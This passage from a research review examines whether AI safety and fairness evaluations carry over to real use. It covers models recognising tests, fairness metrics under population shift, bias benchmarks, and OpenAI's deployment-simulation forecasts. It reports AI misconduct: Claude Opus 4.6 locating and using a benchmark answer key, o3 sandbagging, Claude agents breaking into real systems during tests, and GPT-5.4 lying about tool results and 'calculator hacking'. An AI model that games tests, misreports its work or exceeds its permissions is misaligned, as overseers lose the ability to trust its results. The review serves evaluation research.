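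### The TRACE audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation) for deciding what a developer can still claim. It takes a sentence from a safety report and produces a version that the evidence supports.

1. The auditor quotes the claim and specifies the behaviour, the model version, the intended setting and any threshold.
2. The auditor writes versions of the test tasks that resemble ordinary use. People who do not know which version is which try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the features that give the test away.
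3. The auditor gathers whatever evidence of recognition is available, including the model's statements and, if the developer cooperates, its internal signals.
4. The same model runs the ordinary-looking versions, which gives an estimate of the differential with a margin of error. The auditor then removes the telltale features one at a time to see which of them change behaviour.
5. The auditor rewrites the claim to fit the result.

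The effect on a claim depends on its form.

| Claim | What the audit finds | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this | Any differential | The claim, for the tested conditions |
| The rate in use is no higher than in the test | The test provokes the behaviour at least as much as use does | The claim, as an upper limit |
| The rate in use is about 5% | A noticeable differential | A range or a direction, but not the 5% |
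| The rate in use is below 10% | A differential large enough to cross 10% | A claim about the test only |
| Any claim about use | No way to estimate the differential | Nothing yet, plus a note of the evidence needed |

Vishwarupe and colleagues have applied the scheme only to published reports and have not yet run a full audit. One case involves BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark it was working on, found the answer key and used it. The score still records what the model did on the benchmark, but users cannot infer from it how often the model will answer their own research questions. Even the claim that the model can do such research should be made cautiously, because finding an answer key is a different skill.

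They class the SWE-bench claim as undetermined because Anthropic measured how often the model recognised the test but did not compare its performance on matched ordinary tasks. They call the destructive-action claim a candidate for reversal. That goes further than the evidence, because recognition in 16% of runs does not by itself show whether the model became more careful, more reckless or neither.

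The share of runs in which a model recognises a test could, in principle, limit how much recognition affects the results. A gap of 20 percentage points between test and real use can arise only if the setting changes what happens in at least 20% of runs. Suppose Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recognition rate of 16% were exact, the model took no destructive actions in the test, and recognition were the only reason its behaviour differed between the two settings. The rate of destructive actions in matching real tasks could then be anywhere from zero, if recognition changed no outcomes, to 16%, if every recognised run would otherwise have ended in destruction. This range is wide, and even the 16% is uncertain because the measure is not calibrated.

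### Worse behaviour under test

A model that recognises a test may also behave worse, perhaps because nothing in the scenario seems to matter. When Nayan and colleagues told one small model that a task was hypothetical, its outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but clear compliance hardly changed. Most of the difference was a rise in ambiguous answers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "deployment" lowered it by the same amount.

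Their largest comparison shows that the apparent effect of announcing a test depends on the baseline. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% for the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both labels made the models more cautious, by similar amounts, so the models appear to behave better for a grader only when the plain requests are the baseline.

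OpenAI found that a model's awareness of being tested and its misbehaviour can rise together. In a test of deliberate underperformance, the share of o3's responses that reasoned about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between a late stage of training and release, while the share that showed misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. These results do not establish that one caused the other, but they are evidence against the idea that awareness always makes a model look safer.

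If a test makes a model behave worse than it does in ordinary use, the score overstates the harm and can serve as a cautious upper limit. Evaluators cannot assume this, because whether a test makes behaviour worse or better varies between models and tasks.

Accidents in 2026 showed that a model's belief that it is in a simulation can be dangerous. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation, but the models had real internet access. According to *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, Claude agents that attacked real targets sometimes appeared to think that parts of their surroundings, including the people they were attacking, were simulated or part of the test.

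People disagree about how much the models are to blame. The same post quotes an Anthropic statement that attributes its incidents more to the test setup and operations than to alignment. The post's author replies that a consistent tendency to form unreasonable beliefs is itself an alignment failure if it leads to serious harm. One contributor to the discussion points to a passage in Anthropic's guidance for Claude saying that exploiting a broken training environment is generally acceptable. A model that mistakes the real internet for such an environment could apply the same rule there.

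Nobody ran the same models on the same tasks with an accurate description of the network, so it is unknown how much the false statement contributed to the incidents. For documentation, it matters more that the evaluators' own stated condition was false. An evaluation card filled in honestly at the time would have described a simulation, and its readers would have taken the break-ins as harmless evidence of skill.

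A useful record would separate what the evaluators told the model, what was true of the environment, and what the model said about the environment. Evaluators can use network logs to confirm whether a system was isolated without assuming anything about what the model recognised.

### A condition that evaluators can only bound

Evaluators can document most of a test's conditions, including the prompts, tools, instructions, any rewound conversations, and how often the model recognised the test, with the method and unit used for each rate. Before release, they can only put limits on how much the model's behaviour in use will differ from its behaviour in the test, and those limits apply only to one version of the model and to the kinds of ordinary use they have imitated.

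Detecting a difference in harm rates between two settings takes many runs when harm is rare. An evaluator needs about 50 runs in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 1% and 2%, the number is about 2,300. Some tasks, including many of the sabotage scenarios, have no ordinary version to run. Once a product is in use, developers can check their estimates against real traffic, as OpenAI has begun to do for test awareness.

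Full disclosure also carries a risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that developers could train a model to ignore the published cues that reveal a test while its behaviour still depended on others. They suggest keeping some checks private and changing them over time, so an outside auditor may have to confirm details that the public record omits.

The invented chatbot company could still report more than "2% harmful". Suppose it rewrote its 1,000 prompts in the style of real customer messages and the judge marked 26 answers as harmful instead of 20. Assuming the two runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would be −0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. The company could report that it found no clear difference, but could not rule out a rate nearly twice as high with customer-style prompts.

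## Field studies of fairness metrics in new populations

Unlike a harm rate, which describes one set of answers, a fairness score compares groups of people. It can therefore change when any of the groups changes, even if the model and the judge stay the same. Researchers have documented such changes in hospitals, skin clinics and census data, and more recently in simulated hiring by language models.

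### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a lender wants to know which of its existing borrowers will miss a payment. Its model scores 300 borrowers in each of two towns and flags those it predicts will miss one. A year later, the lender compares the flags with which borrowers missed a payment.

| | Northtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment | 63 | 105 |
| Flagged, paid on time | 42 | 70 |
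| Not flagged, missed a payment | 27 | 45 |
| Not flagged, paid on time | 168 | 80 |
| All borrowers | 300 | 300 |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. The model flags 105 of 300 borrowers in Northtown (35%) and 175 of 300 in Southtown (58%), so it fails this requirement.

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require the model to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. Its recall, the share of late payers it flags, is 70% in both towns. But the model fails this test too, because its false positive rate, the share of reliable payers it flags, is 20% in Northtown (42 of 210) and 47% in Southtown (70 of 150).

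Predictive parity requires flags to be right equally often in both groups. The model meets this requirement because its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 60% in each town. The lender can therefore truthfully say that its flags are equally trustworthy in both towns, even though the model wrongly flags reliable payers in Southtown more than twice as often as in the other town.

### The identity behind the conflict

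The conflict comes from the base rate, the share of borrowers who miss a payment, which is 30% in Northtown and 50% in Southtown. Call it *p*. Correct flags make up *p* × recall of all borrowers in a town. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones on average, so wrong flags make up *p* × recall × (1 − precision)/precision. All the wrong flags fall on reliable payers, who are 1 − *p* of the town. Dividing by that share gives

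false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If a model has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.7, its false positive rate in each group is 0.467 times the ratio of late payers to on-time payers. That ratio is 0.43 at a base rate of 30% and 1 at a base rate of 50%, so the false positive rates are 20% and 47%. A model that catches some late payers and wrongly flags some on-time payers can't have equal precision, recall and false positive rates across groups with different base rates.

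*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. If precision and recall were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

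A fairness claim should therefore specify the population, because it describes a model and a set of people together. Suppose the lender builds a better model, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 20% in both towns, and both have a base rate of 30%. The model then meets all three definitions. If a factory closes and Southtown's base rate rises to 50%, the same model flags 45% of borrowers there instead of 35%, and its precision there rises from 60% to 78%. The error rates are still equal across the two towns, but the model no longer meets the other two definitions.

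Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove this in general. The share of a group that a model flags is *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate, so each extra point on the base rate adds recall minus false positive rate, here half a point. Demographic parity survives only if the changes in the two groups happen to cancel or the model is no better than chance. (A remark in the paper suggests that equal proportional changes would also preserve it. That is wrong in general: with this model, doubling a base rate of 20% adds 10 points to the flagged share, and doubling one of 40% adds 20.)

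The proof assumes that the distribution of the model's inputs stays the same among late payers in each town, and among reliable payers. If the factory's closure produces late payers with spotless credit histories, the model will miss more late payers. Recall in Southtown will fall, and the error rates will no longer be equal.

### Health cost in place of health need

Equal error rates and predictive parity both rely on the recorded outcome being a sound measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial system in which the outcome was the problem. Hospitals used it to find patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race.

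The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), so the algorithm looked fair as a predictor of spending. But among patients at the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

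Both findings can be true because care for Black patients costs about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending understates how ill Black patients are. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that keep poorer patients from care, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors and lower trust in the health system.

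To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

| Predicted outcome | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
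| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, though any of the three might have seemed a reasonable way to find patients who need help. The study's best-known estimate is higher still, with the Black share of automatically selected patients rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. This estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones using their actual health in the year of the forecast. No algorithm has this information in advance, so the 46.5% is an ideal rather than a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

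The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The algorithm lacked construct validity in the sense Jacobs and Wallach describe, because hospitals wanted to measure patients' need and the developers had operationalised it as cost. A note that the algorithm predicts cost would probably not have exposed the problem, since this was already known. A Society of Actuaries review had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost. The developers would also have had to document the intended use, which was finding patients who need help, and whether anyone had compared the scores with illness in each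 racial group, since a blank entry for that comparison would have been a useful warning.

The study covers insured patients at one hospital, and its count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap in health is wider than the count shows. Black patients were also sicker at the same score on measurements that do not depend on a recorded diagnosis, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

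### From American clinics to Colombian ones

Even with a suitable outcome, a model can treat groups alike in one place and not in another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise 26 common skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. The model counted as accurate if the right condition was among its top three guesses. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on 1,924 American test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

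The researchers then tested which parts of the data had changed and found that all of them had. The Colombian patients were older. Three conditions differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed, even for patients with the same condition. For example, women over 65 with one type of growth typically had three photographs per case in the American data and five in the Colombian data.

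This combination is harder to handle than the lender's factory closure. Equal error rates still hold in a new population if the model's inputs keep the same distribution among people in the same group with the same outcome. Demographic parity still holds if the inputs keep the same distribution within each group. The Colombian cases met neither condition. Reweighting the American results could correct for the older patients, but not for photographs unlike those in the American test.

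In a second case, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in a hospital's general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units. A report that gave only the largest accuracy gap between age groups would have missed this change, because that gap was about 7 points in both settings.

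The researchers adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across ages. This reduced the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8 in the general units, where the model was trained, but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A fairness certificate from the general units would have been accurate for those units but harmful to anyone who relied on it in the cardiac units.

The target population changed in both cases, and in Colombia the way patients supplied photographs also changed. A Colombian clinic told that the skin model had been tested on adults from two US states would have known that the 1.05-point gap might not apply, but could not have predicted a gap of nearly 13 points. For the intensive care model, naming the hospital would not have been specific enough, because its units treated patients for different reasons and the model was not given that information.

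Schrouff and colleagues warn that their tests can miss changes when samples are small. The tests can show that a condition for transfer has failed, but finding no change does not prove that the condition holds.

### Parity across states and years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) made a broader comparison possible than the two medical cases, which are too few to show how often fairness fails to carry over. It provides prediction tasks built from US census surveys, such as predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a separate dataset for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in every year from 2014 to 2018.

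The researchers trained a model on one state's data and adjusted it to meet demographic parity by race in that state. In other states, its accuracy and parity could each rise or fall, so it might no longer meet demographic parity. Results varied much less over time than across states. A national model that met demographic parity on 2014 data still met it on 2018 data, although its accuracy fell slightly.

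Ding and colleagues did not explain why parity was more stable over time than across states. One possible explanation, suggested by Asiaee and Aryan's later formula, is that the share of high earners in each racial group changed little over the four years, or changed similarly across groups, but differed widely between states. Those years contained no recession, so the result is weak evidence that parity would remain stable during one.

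The unadjusted model predicted high incomes for white people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people, and a national-level adjustment cut this gap to about 0.3 points. A national gap near zero does not guarantee parity in each state, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel. A developer who reports parity needs to say whether it holds in each state or only nationally.

The study also re-examined UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 survey and used in more than 300 fairness papers. It uses the same $50,000 income threshold, but in 1994 only about one woman in nine and one Black person in eight earned that much. A standard model therefore correctly classified 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, compared with 85% of everyone, because it could do well by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. When the researchers moved the threshold, the size of the unfairness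 changed, and so did the amount of accuracy lost by removing it.

A written statement could have helped a great deal here. The dataset's documentation gave its source only as the 1994 census database, so Ding and colleagues had to search survey records to find the exact source. Listing the share of each group above the threshold would have shown readers that the high accuracy for women was mostly a result of where the threshold was set. For the state comparisons, the note "parity by race in California, 2018" would have been enough to discourage a user in Texas from assuming the same result.

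These experiments show how the metrics behave but not how much harm a transfer would do, because nobody makes decisions about people by predicting their census income. Ding and colleagues also describe their data as entirely US-centric.

### Stereotype tests and their categories

Fairness tests for language models also have populations, though these are often harder to identify. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) audited four benchmarks that present pairs of sentences, one meant to express a stereotype and one meant not to. In the title's example, the model reads a sentence praising Norwegian salmon (with "Norwegian" misspelled), then chooses between a sentence about an exchange student who stars in art shows and one about an exchange student who stars on the football team. The dataset labels this a test of racial stereotypes, but Norwegian is not a race,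 the opening sentence is about a fish, and it is unclear which answer a fair model should prefer.

Four of the researchers labelled samples of about 100 tests from each benchmark and looked for such faults.

| Benchmark | Tests with no fault found | Tests with at most basic language or consistency faults |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
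| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The last column shows that few of the tests become acceptable when spelling, grammar and similar slips are ignored, so the audit was not mostly about typing errors. However, the labels reflect the researchers' own judgment, and the audit does not establish how much a model's score would change without the faulty items.

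The construct was again the condition that failed, because the benchmarks often lacked a clear account of what counts as a stereotype. A general statement of purpose would not have exposed this unless someone also compared it with the items. The stated scope of CrowS-Pairs was historically disadvantaged groups in the United States, but one of its items compares a Scottish racehorse with an American one.

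The same statement does tell readers in other countries that the categories may not fit theirs. Blodgett and colleagues note that the importance of different stereotypes varies with place and history. A model could score perfectly on every American racial category and still treat people in India differently by caste, because no item covers caste. Categories with the same name can also differ in meaning. In Schrouff and colleagues' skin data, clinicians recorded the sex of most U.S. patients, while the Colombian patients reported their own. A fairness record should therefore name the groups and state who assigned people to them and how.

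### Bias benchmarks against realistic uses

Later studies tested whether bias benchmarks predict how language models behave in ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared what they call trick tests with three realistic writing tasks. In one trick test, the model must identify who "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another checks whether a male or female word is more likely to follow "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers scored gender bias with the same formulas in both kinds of test.

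Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one scored as the least biased on every trick test. On the realistic tasks, it scored as the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results for four Google models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that wrote balanced bedtime stories did not necessarily write balanced English exercises.

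Nine comparisons are too few to prove that the trick tests are useless. If the tests really picked the right model half the time, and the comparisons were independent, they would still be right two or fewer times out of nine about 9% of the time. But newer work also casts doubt on bias tests. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concludes that tests of what models associate with social groups do not reliably predict whether those associations leak into decisions, and reviews earlier cases in which a bias score changed but behaviour did not.

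One problem is that templates do not resemble conversations. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that templates make it hard to tell whether a model shows a bias or only knows that the bias exists. The harms people encounter when using a chatbot may also differ from those the templates test. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) examines whether a chatbot treats users differently because of their names, on the grounds that people may more often ask a chatbot to help with their own résumés than to screen other people's.

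Hiring provides the clearest evidence that a small change of context can bring back a bias that a test had ruled out. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender. The models showed little bias when given a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, even though the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate.

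The gaps favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because models also responded to membership of a college's alumni network. The models' written reasoning contained neutral justifications for the biased decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports that racial bias in résumé screening reversed between model generations and depended on the prompt.

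In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, the earlier test results did not hold when the deployment context changed. If those tests had been labelled "no employer details in the prompt", a company that included such details would have known that its own prompt was untested. It would still have needed to rerun the test with its own text to learn that the bias would return and whom it would favour. The experiment was a simulation, and its real résumés all came from information technology, so its 12-point figure is not an estimate for any particular employer.

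Companies may also be using a different system from the one that was benchmarked. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the programming interface (API) that evaluators normally use and the chat website that the public uses. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API. BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias that developers often report, was among the benchmarks with significant differences. Supplying publicly circulated versions of the websites' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap. The companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers on the website, so different model versions may explain some of the gap.

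Auditing employers one at a time can also miss harm that arises when their models make similar decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared ten families of models and found that the later stages of training made their hiring decisions more alike and were associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants. Suppose three employers each reject half of younger and half of older applicants, so that all three meet demographic parity by age. If their decisions are independent for younger applicants but always agree for older ones, all three will reject one in eight younger applicants and half of older applicants. No single employer's fairness score would reveal this difference, so the paper calls for regulators to measure how much firms' biases overlap.

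One response is to test models in the settings where people will use them. *HALF* (2025) does this for nine kinds of application and finds that good performance on neutral benchmark tasks does not guarantee fairness in realistic ones. It combines the results into one score from 0 to 100, giving more weight to applications where bias could do more harm. This makes models easier to compare, but a hospital would learn more from the medical result than from an average whose weights someone else chose.

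### Methods for preserving fairness

Several methods are designed to keep a model fair after conditions change, and each uses an assumption in place of the missing evidence about the new population. Asiaee and Aryan offer one for the lender's situation, in which only base rates change. If the lender knows that recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 20%, and the model flags 45% of Southtown, it can calculate the new base rate as (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 50% without waiting to see who misses a payment. The same calculation corrects a harm rate for a judge's mistakes. The lender then sets a new threshold for each town to restore demographic parity.

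The method requires knowing which group each new person belongs to, and it assumes that the old error rates still hold. The model would also flag 45% of Southtown if the base rate had stayed at 30% and the false positive rate had risen to 34%. The lender would then conclude that more people were missing payments when the model was just making more mistakes. Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, where they could ensure that the assumption held, but it did not hold in Schrouff and colleagues' Colombian data.

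*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) makes a weaker assumption. The auditor sets a limit on how much the population can differ from the sample, without specifying how it will change, and the method calculates the worst unfairness possible within that limit. This also allows for chance differences in the sample, which can matter even if the population stays the same. If a model flags 35% of each of two groups in the long run, a test with 500 people from each can easily show a gap of up to 6 points by chance. But the auditor has to choose the limit. A small one may exclude the population the model will be used on, and a large one may allow so much unfairness that the guarantee is useless.

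A third approach builds stability into the definition of fairness. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) calls a classifier fair if it remains stable when the mix of groups changes. The guarantee covers every possible mix, so nobody has to know the new one. This would suit a company whose customers are getting older. In Colombia, though, the mix of ages was only one of the differences, and the guarantee would not have covered the new photographs or disease rates.

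Karvonen and Marks instead adjust the language model's internal activations, shifting each one to a neutral midpoint along the directions that correspond to race and gender. They found those directions using invented examples, yet the change reduced the hiring gaps in their realistic tests to under 2.5 points, and usually to under 1. An employer can do this only with access to the model's internals, and only for attributes that someone has thought to look for. Adjusting for race and gender provides no evidence about age, the attribute that *Monocultural Biases* found to be a problem.

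All of these methods still require some cases from the new setting. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting them before deployment. If accuracy is around 80%, about 150 labelled cases from each of two age groups would give a clinic an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Colombia. Detecting a gap of 3 percentage points with the same probability would take nearly 3,000 cases from each group.

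## Predictions and records from deployed systems

After release, a developer can compare its test results with what the product does in use. OpenAI has done this for its chatbots by forecasting how often a new model would misbehave and then measuring how often it did. Crash reports and published mileage make it possible to compare automated cars with human drivers in the same cities.

### Replaying real conversations

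OpenAI announced its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which takes a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counts the known kinds. The forecast for each kind is the share of replies that show it. After release, the same judge model assesses a sample of the new model's real replies.

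The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involve misaligned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, but worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for earlier releases.

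### Forecasts and outcomes

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it gets the direction of change right. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

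This advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from the GPT-5.4 forecast. The difficult prompts were wrong in six cases, and three of those concern extremism, where every model had zero failures and the prompts therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times.

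Predicting the rates themselves is harder, and a simpler alternative to the simulation is to assume that they will not change. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
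| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly. Its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times too low. It predicted a decrease from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate more than tripled.

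Overall, the simulation did not beat the no-change assumption. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.66, against a threshold of 0.05). The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, and the simulation would have had the better average if one category, invented facts, had been left out. The test therefore doesn't show that the no-change assumption is better either.

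The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But choosing those cases puts the no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it is by definition wrong by at least that factor in each.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. Most of this correlation is probably because common misbehaviours stay common. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the new model's rates correlate at 0.87 with the old model's rates and at 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts. Both predictors have a median error of about 1.5-fold.

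OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but only the first of two sets was registered before the model's release, on March 6. The researchers then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform either the no-change assumption or the difficult prompts. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected errors in the figures for both baselines, which made both stronger. The simulation's final advantage over the difficult prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which the researchers say is not confirmatory. The study is more useful because it discloses these changes than it would have been if it had reported only its success.

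### Changed traffic or an unrealistic simulation

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulation does not reproduce the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors after release by having GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. Since these conversations matched real use, any gap between the simulated and real rates came from the simulation, for instance from tools that behaved differently. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own users' conversations with its simulated rates on conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

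The two errors multiply. Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies when it replays old conversations, 20 when it replays new ones and 40 in real use. Changed traffic and the unrealistic simulation each contribute a factor of two, so the forecast of 10 is four times too low. If the figures are 20, 10 and 20, each error is still twofold, but they cancel and the forecast matches the real rate. One accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulation is realistic.

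For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. A developer can check for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations, but the effect of changed traffic is unknown until people use the new model.

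Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and call outside services, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the tool simulator could consult the original run, the code, past tool responses and read-only services. Because GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the runs, a different model might still notice differences.

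### Recognising a replay

Replays of real conversations also gave models fewer signs of a test than conventional tests did. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions.

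The model's reasoning during the tasks followed a similar pattern. Statements that it was being tested for alignment appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. Reasoning about grading or oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of runs in those tests. On all three measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

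These results remove one likely source of error, but a replay can still give the wrong rate even when the model does not identify it as a test. For example, if the search tool in the replay works slightly differently from the one in deployment, the model may misuse it more or less often.

### The conversations OpenAI left out

The study's results also have validity conditions. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For the main forecasts, they excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts, employees, the API and the coding product Codex. They tested only the versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering, and only one reply per conversation. A company that builds a medical assistant on the API therefore can't assume that the study's rates apply to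 its patients, who may upload test results or ask questions that ChatGPT users rarely ask.

The forecasts also depend on the judge. The same judge marks the replies before and after release, so a forecast can look perfect even if the judge misses half of the harmful answers both times. A match between the two rates shows that the forecast predicted the judge's marks correctly, but only separate checks on the judge can show whether those marks reflect misbehaviour.

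Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 public ones from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The simulation with WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance (50%) but not accurate enough to settle a close comparison.

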